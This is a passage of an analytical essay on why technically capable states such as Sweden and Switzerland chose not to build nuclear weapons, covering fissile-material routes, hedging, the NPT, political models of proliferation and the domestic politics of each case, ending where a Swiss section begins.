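# Why technically capable states chose not to build nuclear weapons

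## What it takes to build a bomb, and what it means to decline

Nuclear restraint is a capable state's decision not to build nuclear weapons, and most capable states have made it. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten states that have obtained the bomb since 1945, nine of which hold it today, and another 22 that have at some time run the kind of plant that makes bomb material without going on to build a bomb. Forecasters in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) attributes much of the failure of those forecasts to nuclear reversal, which means stopping a weapons programme or giving up finished weapons.

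The most informative cases are Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. All nine governments seriously considered nuclear weapons, and most spent money on them, but only South Africa built any. How much each government gave up depends on how far it had got, which is mainly a matter of how close it was to obtaining the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

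### Two routes to the material

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Their atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. A state cannot mine either material, so it has to make one of them.

The first route is enrichment. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, which exploit the tiny difference in weight between the two isotopes. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers want close to 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material, so outsiders pay close attention to the enrichment level. *Demystifying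 the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) points out that uranium enriched above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses.

The second route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel among intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, a state must dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. A reactor that uses heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium, so a state with such a reactor can skip enrichment.

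A rough calculation gives the scale. Engineers measure a reactor's output of heat in megawatt-days, and a heavy-water reactor yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each one. Take a 40-megawatt reactor, a size that would pass for a research machine, and run it for 250 days:

40 MW × 250 days = 10,000 megawatt-days

10,000 × 0.9 g = 9,000 g, or 9 kg of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity". By that measure, this one reactor makes about a bomb's worth of plutonium in a year, provided the state can also reprocess the fuel. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, complains that writers often quote the 8 kg figure as the minimum for a bomb. The agency means an approximate amount at which it can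 no longer rule out a bomb, and a skilled designer may need less.

Commercial power stations make far more plutonium than this, all of it contained in spent fuel. A country with a nuclear power industry may therefore need only a reprocessing plant to obtain weapons material, and foreign governments have objected to such plants much more often than to the reactors.

According to Levite and Dalton, a nuclear force requires not only fissile material but also a working warhead, a delivery system, a military organisation able to handle the weapons, and a political strategy for the whole effort. They say the warhead takes considerable physics and engineering, but they call fissile material the critical bottleneck. A small team can design a warhead in an ordinary building and keep the finished design in a filing cabinet. Every kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium, however, has to come from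 a costly industrial plant that is hard to hide and needs specialised equipment, some of it available only from foreign suppliers.

Analysts also focus on the material because they can count it. This is a weaker reason, and Levite and Dalton warn that the habit can mislead badly. A state may have enough uranium but no usable warhead, or the reverse. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and related activities, but no international body is responsible for looking for warhead work. Foreign governments have to learn about that work from spies, satellites and informants.

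### Latency, hedging and the treaty that permits both

Scholars who compile nuclear histories usually divide the path to a bomb into stages. A state is exploring when officials or scientists study the weapons option with some political backing. It is pursuing when its leaders have decided to seek the bomb and the state is building what it needs to make one. It has acquired the bomb when it has a weapon or has exploded a device.

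Many states have the means to build a bomb but have not decided to build one. Latency is having the facilities and skills to build a weapon without having built one. Hedging is keeping latency on purpose, so that a later government could build quickly. Levite's 2002 article identified hedging as a national strategy in its own right, between pursuit of the bomb and rollback, and argued that it explains the behaviour of many states that others had classed as would-be nuclear powers. Latency and hedging can look identical from outside. Participants at a 2014 workshop, summarised by Pilat in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, agreed that intentions cannot be inferred from latency alone. One participant proposed checking whether a state also does some work on turning material into weapons, which a hedging state does and a merely latent one has no reason to do. That test is sensible, but it relies entirely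 on the activity that outsiders see least well.

The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from the states that have it, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it judges that its supreme interests require it. The treaty does not define "manufacture", and Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood what this allowed, because governments would formally renounce the bomb only if they could keep some route back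 to it in an emergency. A member may therefore enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, and come within months of a weapon, without clearly breaking the treaty.

This is one reason why authors disagree on how many states have abstained. Whitlark and Mehta call a state latent if it has ever had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, and find 32. Ten of those built the bomb, 17 had a weapons programme but did not finish it, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) only ever had energy programmes. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries could build the bomb in a crash effort. That estimate is based on industry and expertise, which a country can have without either kind of plant, so the two counts don't measure the same thing. Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006),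 uses Stephen Meyer's 1984 model of technical capability and concludes that only about one capable state in five has built the weapon, compared with about one in three on Whitlark and Mehta's list.

The number of states that wanted the bomb is even less certain. Levite and Dalton estimate that about thirty explored it between the 1950s and the 1980s. But Levite (2019) had already argued in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that such lists are inflated, because alarmist intelligence estimates attributed weapons ambitions to governments that had little or no real desire for them, and later scholars adopted those estimates. If he is right, some states celebrated for their restraint never much wanted the bomb. Every statistical test of why states abstain relies on one of these lists and inherits its errors. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus fit no category, since they became independent with Soviet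 warheads on their soil and gave them up. Whitlark and Mehta do not include them among their ten.

### Three explanations of why states build

Sagan's article challenged a near-consensus that governments seek the bomb when, and only when, they face a serious military threat they cannot meet by other means. He called this view the security model and offered two competing models.

In the security model, a strong state whose rival acquires nuclear weapons can build its own. A weaker state can rely on a nuclear-armed ally that promises to use its weapons on the weaker state's behalf, an arrangement known as extended deterrence or a nuclear umbrella. But the weaker state cannot be sure that the ally would risk a nuclear attack on itself to keep that promise. Under this model, states forgo the bomb when the threat fades or when they find the ally's promise believable. Sagan mainly criticizes the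 evidence for this model. Leaders have every reason to say afterwards that they acted for national security, and historians too often start from the decision and infer a threat that "must" have caused it.

In his second model, domestic politics, the bomb serves the interests of scientists and officials in the atomic energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who need a popular success. A foreign threat gives them an opportunity to push for it. Sagan's main example is India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, and the security model predicts that India would have rushed to build one or sought a nuclear ally. It did neither consistently. Officials argued for years, partly over cost. Prime Minister Shastri's side estimated that an arsenal would cost $42–84 million, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, claimed that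 fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test in 1974, she consulted only a handful of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion. Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that none of this proves her motive, which she never explained, but it is stronger evidence than the timing alone.

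The third model concerns norms, shared beliefs about what a respectable modern state does. Sagan compares nuclear weapons to national airlines, which poor countries set up because a modern state is supposed to have one. Building the bomb can bring similar prestige, and so can renouncing it. He doubts that such beliefs spread on their own and thinks powerful states have to back them first.

The three models explain the NPT's role differently. In the first, the treaty matters because it reassures each member that its neighbours are also abstaining, or at least that there will be some warning if they stop, and the nuclear powers' disarmament pledge only placates public opinion. In the second, the treaty creates officials whose careers depend on it and gives opponents of the bomb an argument to use at home, so a broken disarmament pledge does real damage. Each model also suggests a different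 change to look for when a programme ends: in the threat, in who governs, or in what the bomb symbolises.

Sagan thinks each model fits some cases well and others badly. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, disagrees and argues that domestic politics and norms matter but depend on underlying security conditions. But almost any domestic dispute about the bomb has some security condition behind it, so this argument makes the security model hard to refute. The model is more convincing where it predicts the timing of a state's nuclear decisions.

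### Wanting it less, being unable, being caught

The models concern motive, but someone who wants to prevent a bomb needs to group the factors by what outsiders can affect. Demand-side incentives, such as an ally's protection or the damage a programme would do to the state's own economy or army, make a state want the weapon less. Supply-side controls deny it the materials, equipment or knowledge to build one. Detection reveals a hidden programme to outsiders.

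Writers often treat the last two as one, and I think this obscures a real dispute. Hymans argues that inspection, export controls and the threat of sanctions cannot explain why so few states built the bomb. Technical capacity spread widely long before 1997, when a new protocol began to give IAEA inspections some credibility, yet the predicted wave of new nuclear states did not come. Whitlark and Mehta give much of the credit to American and Soviet efforts to restrict the technology, and they note that the United States has used sanctions, sabotage and the threat of force against states it caught. Hymans's timing argument is strong against the claim that states were kept short of equipment, but weaker against detection as an explanation, because intelligence services were watching for bomb programmes decades before inspections became effective.

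A simple rule helps to show when detection should matter. It is an illustration only, and no cabinet ever worked this way. Let B be the benefit a government expects from the bomb, C the costs it bears even if nobody finds out, p the chance that outsiders catch the programme in time, and S the penalty if they do. The government abstains when

B < C + pS

The units below are arbitrary.

| Situation | B | C | S | p | C + pS | Result |
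|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb not worth its own cost | 40 | 60 | 200 | 0 | 60 | Abstains |
| Worth it, little chance of exposure | 100 | 60 | 200 | 0.1 | 80 | Builds |
| Worth it, better chance of exposure | 100 | 60 | 200 | 0.3 | 120 | Abstains |
| Worth it, feeble penalty | 100 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 90 | Builds |

In the first row B is below C, so the government would abstain even if there were no chance of detection. In the second and third rows the decision depends on the probability of detection, and the tipping point is p = (B − C)/S, here 40/200, or one in five. In the last row exposure is certain but doesn't change the decision, because the penalty is smaller than B − C.

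Alliances affect this sum in two ways. A security guarantee, a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, lowers B because a protected state has less use for its own bomb. If a guarantee lowers B from 100 to 40, the state is in the first row and nobody needs to monitor it. The threat to withdraw the guarantee belongs in S. It is a conditional incentive because it works only if the protector is likely to notice cheating. The threat is also awkward to carry out, because withdrawing protection raises B again and gives the offending state more reason to finish its bomb.

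The rule leaves out hedging, which gets a government some of B for much less than C, with little exposure to S as long as it declares its plants and allows inspections. Whitlark and Mehta expect more states to hedge for that reason. The rule also treats a government as one person with settled values, when the scientists, generals and finance ministers inside it may each value B differently. Hymans doubts that leaders who choose the bomb weigh the drawbacks at all. He argues that because the consequences are so uncertain, the choice comes from fear and pride, and the leaders who make it see the weapon as an absolute necessity. For a leader like that, B is effectively unlimited, and no realistic value of p or S will stop him, although colleagues or voters still might.

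## Sweden: a divided governing party and a cheaper reactor

Sweden spent more than twenty years preparing to build nuclear weapons but never decided to build them. It was a neutral country across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, with its own uranium, able physicists and an aircraft industry. In the mid-1950s its commander-in-chief wanted the bomb and its prime minister leaned towards it, and in a 1957 poll slightly more Swedes supported it than opposed it. In August 1968 Sweden signed the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. Much of the evidence for what happened in between comes from Thomas Jonter, a professor of international relations at Stockholm University, who studied the archives of the two organisations that ran the programme.

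### A weapons plan inside a power programme

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Swedish military leaders asked a new defence research agency, FOA, how Sweden might use the technology. FOA answered in 1948 that the prospects were good and that a weapon would take about eight years, probably longer. The government had meanwhile set up AB Atomenergi (AE) to develop civilian nuclear power, keeping four-sevenths of the shares and leaving the rest to 24 industrial firms. On 28 December 1949, FOA and AE agreed to work in "close and confidential collaboration". According to Jonter's 2002 report for Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, FOA would design the weapon and study its effects, while AE would supply the uranium, the reactors, the heavy water and a reprocessing plant.

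AE chose reactors that run on natural uranium and heavy water because Sweden had very large deposits of uranium-bearing shale, while enriched uranium was hard to obtain. The United States restricted its export at the time, and a Swedish enrichment plant looked too costly and too difficult. In 1956 parliament adopted this policy of self-sufficiency, which Swedes called "the Swedish way", with a plan for five or six reactors in ten years. The reactors also suited a weapons programme, because they would make plutonium from domestic fuel that no foreign supplier had a right to inspect.

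However, a reactor has to be run differently for electricity than for bombs. A weapon needs plutonium that is almost entirely plutonium-239, and other isotopes build up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. A weapons producer therefore has to change the fuel often, preferably without shutting the reactor down, while a power company leaves it in for as long as it can to save money. In January 1958 AE told FOA that a separate military reactor would be cheaper and simpler than one that served both purposes. Such a reactor could yield 40 kg of plutonium a year, starting in about 1965.

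FOA's scientists had designed a programme to produce 100 tactical weapons, the kind an army uses on the battlefield. With the IAEA's 8 kg as a rough amount for one bomb, the plutonium would have taken this long:

100 × 8 kg = 800 kg

800 kg ÷ 40 kg a year = 20 years

A good design would have needed less plutonium, and a second reactor would have halved the time. Even so, Sweden would have had to run a plutonium industry for many years to build an arsenal of that size.

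Sweden never ordered the military reactor and instead built two heavy-water power reactors. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started up in July 1963 and heated a suburb. AE had calculated in 1961 that it could also yield 19 kg of plutonium-239 a year, enough for about two bombs by the same measure, but the builders left out the equipment for changing fuel during operation. The designers of the larger reactor at Marviken originally planned to include such equipment. They also tried to superheat the steam inside the reactor, ran into safety problems, and abandoned the project in May 1970, before the reactor had operated.

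Swedes later argued about whether civilian or military aims had come first. In 1985–86 the journalist Christer Larsson wrote in the magazine *Ny Teknik* that the state had shaped its civilian programme to suit the military one. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer whom the government appointed to investigate, concluded that the civilian programme took priority and the military plans had to adapt. Jonter's findings mostly support Forssberg. In the early years AE did only the work FOA asked for, and until the mid-1950s neither organisation knew how far the other had got in separating plutonium. Yet the military option was at least partly deliberate. Krister Wickman, the industry minister, conceded in 1970 that the freedom to choose a bomb later would have meant little unless Sweden could produce uranium, build reactors and make plutonium.

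### How close Sweden came

By 1968 Sweden had a programme that could have produced nuclear weapons "within a few years", according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). Popular accounts sometimes give a much shorter time, putting Sweden six months from a bomb in 1965.

The inventory of 1968 supports the longer estimate. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, so it could not extract plutonium in quantity from its spent fuel. It also lacked a secure supply of heavy water free of foreign conditions, and its only means of delivery were plans to adapt two fighter aircraft, the Lansen and the Draken. The time needed to build a reprocessing plant is enough to rule out six months. In 1960 AE's head of chemistry, Erik Haeffner, estimated that planning a pilot project would take nine months and building the factory another two and a half years. If the government had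 given the order at the start of 1965, the plant would have been ready in the spring of 1968, and Sweden would still have had to separate the plutonium and make a weapon from it. The government might have improvised a smaller plant to save time, but none had been built.

Six months is more plausible as the time needed to build a bomb once the plutonium was available. FOA had concluded in 1955 that it could make a weapon if somebody supplied the material. Cole (1996) goes further in *Atomic Bombast*, saying that Sweden had everything it needed for a bomb by the late 1950s. That is hard to reconcile with the start of Sweden's first power reactor in 1963.

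The programme advanced easily where electricity could justify the spending, and the gaps were in items that someone would have had to buy mainly for the bomb. This is clearest in the record of a meeting between AE and FOA in October 1960. AE's managing director, Harry Brynielsson, said there was no civilian need for a Swedish heavy-water plant. The United States would sell heavy water at much lower cost to buyers who promised to use it peacefully, and it later supplied 180 tonnes for Marviken. Only a bomb required heavy water free of that promise. Reprocessing did have a civilian use, since AE hoped to recycle plutonium as fuel, but Brynielsson questioned why his company should bear the whole 60 million crowns for a plant. FOA's Torsten Magnusson replied that the defence budget would hardly pay for it. AE dropped its heavy-water project in 1961. It later dropped the reprocessing plant too,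 because only a very large one would have paid its way and other countries had begun to sell the service.

### A party that could not agree

Buying those items required a political decision, and the governing party was too divided to make one. Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists had discussed the bomb. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report that called for nuclear weapons, chiefly for use against an invasion but also as a deterrent. The parties then had to choose sides, as Jonter (2019) describes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. The Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had no position yet. The Social Democrats held the premiership throughout these years, but their leaders disagreed about the bomb. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became its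 strongest opponent.

Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, had studied some physics at university and read scientific papers on it. He favoured the bomb at first. At a meeting of his party's board in February 1956, he proposed postponing the decision. He argued that the government did not know enough about the technical requirements and that a Swedish decision to build would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson declared that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, left the meeting in protest. The board agreed to wait until 1958.

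Supporters of the bomb could accept the delay because Sweden had no plutonium beyond laboratory traces, and the reactors that might produce it were still years away.

By July 1958 FOA had prepared two research programmes, a "device" programme to prepare for the production of nuclear weapons and a "protection" programme to study how to defend Sweden against a nuclear attack. Erlander's government recommended the protection programme, arguing that it was too early to choose, and parliament funded it. Even the Conservatives, who wanted tactical nuclear weapons, did not demand a final decision. In December Erlander announced a party committee, which he chaired himself, and appointed members from both camps. A year later the committee advised parliament that the decision could wait until at least the mid-1960s and that FOA should do no research with the direct aim of making weapons.

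The committee struggled to say where defensive research ended, and FOA exploited the ambiguity. Its staff studied weapon designs and calculated production costs under the heading of protection, which Jonter describes as in practice a cover for continued preparations. Swedish politicians called this hedging "freedom of action". *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013) calls it a double-track policy, because the foreign minister, Östen Undén, was campaigning at the United Nations for a test ban during the same years. In 1961 he proposed that states without nuclear weapons form a club and pledge not to acquire them.

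Erlander kept his own opinion to himself, which left his critics free to campaign. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of a citizens' network against a Swedish bomb, known by its initials AMSA. It barred communists from speaking for it or taking a prominent role, so that opponents could not dismiss it as a Soviet front. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. Newspapers and magazines ran nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. Opinion moved a long way:

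| Year | For a Swedish bomb | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |

### Aircraft, uranium and an unspoken promise

The armed services lost their enthusiasm over the same period, largely because of money. The army and the navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear funds and feared for their own budgets. The air force was developing an expensive new fighter and worried that a bomb programme would reduce or end that project. As the Kennedy administration moved away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with large-scale nuclear destruction at the outset, Swedish planners also began to see a smaller role for nuclear weapons. They still wanted to keep the option, but by 1965 the commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for research money. In Cole's view, the wider constraint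 was that Sweden could not pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal all at once, and the Social Democrats would not give up the welfare state.

Cheap uranium from the United States had a slower effect, but it affected Sweden's access to the material for a bomb. At the end of the 1950s Washington cut the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. Jonter gives two non-proliferation motives for the cut: weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from a light-water reactor's spent fuel than from a heavy-water reactor's, and buyers of American uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons.

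A Swedish inquiry in 1959 found that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than imports from the United States. Most members of the state's atomic energy delegation still voted to continue with the domestic mine for the sake of self-sufficiency. But in 1965 a private consortium ordered Sweden's first commercial light-water reactor, at Oskarshamn. In 1966 the United States guaranteed Sweden enough uranium for its first six power reactors until 1996, in return for a pledge of peaceful use. Marviken also had engineering problems, but Bo Aler, a former managing director of AE, told Jonter that the price of enriched uranium was the most important reason for its failure.

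In the earlier rule, B < C + pS, the price cut raised C, the cost of the weapons programme. As long as Sweden wanted heavy-water reactors for electricity, the power programme would pay for much of what a bomb needed. Once light-water reactors were the better buy, a weapons programme would have had to cover those costs itself. This required no threat, although the supply agreement also gave Sweden something to lose.

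The United States feared that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden built the bomb, many other countries would follow, and by 1960 it had a firm policy of opposing a Swedish bomb. It also let Sweden buy and manufacture American missiles, and Sweden's dependence on that technology gave Washington another means of pressure.

American protection is harder to assess. A 1960 National Security Council paper stated that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be ready to help through NATO or the UN. That sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, and Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about it. He thinks Swedish commanders sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the nuclear umbrella now covered them, which made it easier for them and the Conservatives to give up the bomb. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo*, a 2026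 commentary from OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, states however that Sweden secretly received American assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. It cites no document for this, so Jonter's account is safer unless one appears. If he is right, belief in American nuclear protection lowered Sweden's demand for a bomb even though Sweden had no promise it could rely on.

### Which cause came first

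The dates help to separate causes that the histories usually list together.

| Cause | Earliest clear sign | When the effect was plain |
|---|---|---|
| Split in the governing party | February 1956: the walkout from the party board | 1958–59: no research aimed at manufacture |
| Cheap American enriched uranium | End of the 1950s: the price cut | 1965–66: first commercial light-water order, then the supply agreement |
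| Public opposition | 1958: the citizens' petition | 1965: 69% against |
| Belief in American protection | 1960: a paper that Stockholm probably never saw | No firm date |
| The services' budget fears | Around 1960: work on a new defence plan | 1965: the commander-in-chief leaves the choice to politicians |

The party split came first, by about two years. In February 1956 American uranium was not yet a cheap alternative, the council paper did not exist, and the military was united behind the bomb. Public opinion cannot explain the first postponement either, since supporters of the bomb still narrowly outnumbered opponents a year later. In *Sweden's Slippery Slope*, Lind (2026), director of the Swedish branch of a physicians' campaign against nuclear war, credits public opinion and the Social Democratic women with stopping the programme. The women's role better explains what happened in 1956,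 while public opinion matters more for the 1960s, when reopening the question would have meant defying a large majority.

The split in the governing party would not by itself have led Sweden to refuse the bomb. It delayed the decision, and the delay became a refusal because by the mid-1960s the armed services had other priorities, the power industry had chosen another reactor and voters had turned against nuclear weapons. If parliament had chosen the device programme in 1958, a military reactor would have started making plutonium in about 1965 on AE's schedule, just as industry was ordering its first light-water plant. The weapons programme would then have had its own factory, workforce and budget, all of them awkward to cancel. This is speculation, and AE's schedules tended to slip, but it suggests that the early postponements mattered more than the modest reasons for them would imply.

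The security threat to Sweden did not settle the party's quarrel over the bomb, because it was unclear whether having one would make the country safer. According to Cole, the Soviet Union warned that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders reasoned that an arsenal would make their country a likelier target in a war between the blocs. Erlander came to a similar view, telling Undén in 1961 that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Sagan's domestic model therefore best fits the timing of the first delay, while his security model helps explain why so few people fought to reverse it.

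Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's "skillful management", and his management of the party was certainly deliberate. He sounded out both factions before the 1956 meeting, drafted a proposal that each could accept, and put both on his committee. But in 1956 he had not yet turned against the bomb. His doubts date from 1957, his diary shows him unsure how to handle the conflict, and he wrote in his memoirs that he "needed considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to settle his view. Memoirs tend to flatter their authors, but a man claiming foresight would be unlikely to describe himself as undecided for so long. Most likely, Erlander used postponement on purpose to keep his party together and the option open, and used it to give up the bomb only after he changed his mind, at some point between 1957 and 1961.

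Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 and then phased out FOA's work on weapon construction. It ratified the treaty in 1970, and a 1972 agreement with the United States and the IAEA set the rules for international control of its nuclear plants.

### Under NATO's umbrella

Cole warned in 1996 that Sweden's renunciation was "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban". The government has since come to accept nuclear deterrence, but it still opposes owning nuclear weapons. Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became a member in 2024. Membership gives it a written guarantee of the kind of protection that its officers had previously only inferred, and a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies shape nuclear policy.

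Sweden's official position on hosting other countries' nuclear weapons has loosened slightly since it applied to join NATO. During the application, the foreign minister, Tobias Billström, told a Swedish news agency that Sweden would declare unilaterally that it would not allow nuclear weapons on its soil, ThePrint reported. The foreign policy declaration after accession said only that there was no reason to have such weapons on Swedish territory "in peacetime", according to the text quoted by the Russian state agency TASS. In February 2026 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson repeated that doctrine aboard a French aircraft carrier and added that a war could change the situation, according to BSS's *Sweden's PM rules out hosting French nuclear arms in peacetime* (2026). His defence minister, Pål Jonson, said the same month that Sweden should permit deployment in wartime.

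Kristersson had already confirmed in January that Sweden was in early talks with France and Britain about their nuclear forces (Breaking Defense, 2026). Swedish Gripen fighters took part in NATO's annual nuclear exercise that October. From 16 to 18 November, they flew over northern Sweden with Rafales from France's nuclear air force. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?* (2026) describes this as the two countries' first exercise under a new French deterrence initiative. It involved no nuclear weapons, according to Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026). Kristersson remained prime minister after the September election, leading a four-party minority government, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kristersson wird erneut Regierungschef in Schweden* (2026).

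Building a bomb is still not official policy in Sweden, although a newspaper article in January 2026 called for a debate about one. General Michael Claesson, the chief of defence, told Allen (2025), in *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*, that there was no plan to restart the old programme "right now" and that Sweden did not need one as a NATO member. In a Novus survey cited by OSW, 68 percent opposed a national weapon and 17 percent supported one, almost the same proportions as in 1965. Sweden still makes reactor fuel at Västerås, but the plant does not enrich uranium.

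## Switzerland: voters refused a ban, and the bomb was still not built

In 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, announced that the army should have nuclear weapons. Almost two-thirds of voters rejected a constitutional ban on them in April 1962, and in May 1963 a slightly smaller majority rejected a proposal to require a popular vote on any decision to acquire them. Yet Switzerland never built a bomb, or even a plant to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Swiss restraint therefore needs an explanation other than public opposition, which did grow in Sweden while its programme was winding down.

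Much of the evidence comes from the government's own files. Stussi-Lauterburg's official history, *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), is based on papers that the general staff had collected on the president's instructions. Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* later added cabinet minutes and diplomatic letters.

### A physicist, a commission and ten tonnes of uranium

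Nine days after Hiroshima, Colonel Hans Frick wrote to the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, asking him to find out whether Switzerland could defend itself with the new weapon. On 5 November 1945 Kobelt held the conference that founded a Study Commission on Atomic Energy, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* (2019). Paul Scherrer, a physicist at ETH, the federal technical university in Zurich, chaired the commission. Kobelt secretly instructed it to study military uses. When he later asked parliament for research money, he said Switzerland was not planning to arm itself with nuclear weapons. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this statement "a rather liberal interpretation" of the secret instructions. He thinks telling the truth would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad.

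Scherrer was useful partly for his contacts. During the war he had invited Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in Germany's uranium research, to lecture in Zurich, and introduced him to an American intelligence agent who wanted to know how far the Germans had got. After the war the commission used Scherrer's network to look for uranium, trying China in 1947 and later South Africa. In 1954 Belgium agreed to sell ten tonnes from the Katanga mines in the Congo, after Britain and the United States approved the sale. Stussi-Lauterburg leaves open how much Scherrer himself did towards a bomb, because the sources contain too little evidence.

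About half of this uranium went to the army, which kept some five and a half tonnes at a powder factory in Wimmis. That sounds like a lot, but it was natural uranium:

5,500 kg × 0.7% = 38.5 kg of uranium-235

No enrichment plant recovers all the uranium-235, but one that recovered two-thirds would have produced about 26 kg, roughly enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure. By 1964 the general staff was thinking of 50 bombs, which at that rate would have needed about 275 tonnes of natural uranium. This is why the planners kept asking for money to look for uranium in Switzerland.

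### The declaration of 1958

In 1957 the chief of the general staff, Louis de Montmollin, set up a secret committee of officers and officials. Its members all agreed that the army needed nuclear weapons, because without them it would leave a military vacuum in the middle of Europe and invite an attack from the east. Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, contributed a chapter arguing that a neutral state had the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and even a duty to do so if nothing else could protect its territory.

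The ministers took a public position before they had discussed this report. In May 1958 a group of left-wing Social Democrats, pacifists and churchmen began a campaign to ban nuclear weapons. Cerutti writes that Markus Feldmann, the justice minister, then insisted that the government answer the campaigners, and Feldmann's diary shows he wanted to force them to say whether they supported national defence at all. On 11 July the Federal Council declared that the army must have "the most effective weapons", including nuclear ones, and told the military department to continue its studies.

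The council's statement, the most pro-nuclear any Swiss government made, was a reply to domestic critics, but many people took it for a decision to build nuclear weapons. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet minister, told the Swiss ambassador that it was the end of Swiss neutrality. In August the council explained that it had only stated a principle. In October Bindschedler told the Swedish ambassador in writing that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. The public did not hear of this condition. In December a secret decree ordered studies of how Switzerland might buy or make the weapons.

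### Two votes

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. The campaigners used this right to propose a complete ban. The Social Democratic Party was split, much as its Swedish counterpart was. Its leaders opposed the ban and launched a compromise initiative, which would have allowed nuclear weapons only after a compulsory referendum.

| | 1 April 1962 | 26 May 1963 |
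|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ban on making, importing, storing or using nuclear weapons | Compulsory popular vote before the army could have them |
| Yes | 286,895 (34.8%) | 274,061 (37.8%) |
| No | 537,138 | 451,238 |
| Turnout | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Cantons in favour | Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel, Ticino | The same four and Basel-Stadt |

The 1963 totals come from the Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1963). The vote divided by language. Every German-speaking canton voted against the ban, while more than 70 percent of voters in French-speaking Neuchâtel supported it (Bolliger 2010, *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*). Supporters of the ban called nuclear defence collective suicide and said a bomb would make a small country a target. Opponents replied that a ban was premature because small and "clean" bombs might soon be available.

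The argument in 1963 was more about procedure. The Social Democrats complained that citizens could vote on second-rate questions but not on nuclear armament. Their opponents answered that voters could not judge the matter without learning military secrets (Bolliger 2010, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*).

Neither vote was on whether Switzerland should build a bomb, and some who voted No probably wanted only to keep the choice open. Even so, the results rule out public rejection as the reason Switzerland did not build one. They also encouraged the planners. The general staff ordered its main feasibility study in April 1963, a year after the first vote and seven weeks before the second.

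### Nobody to buy from

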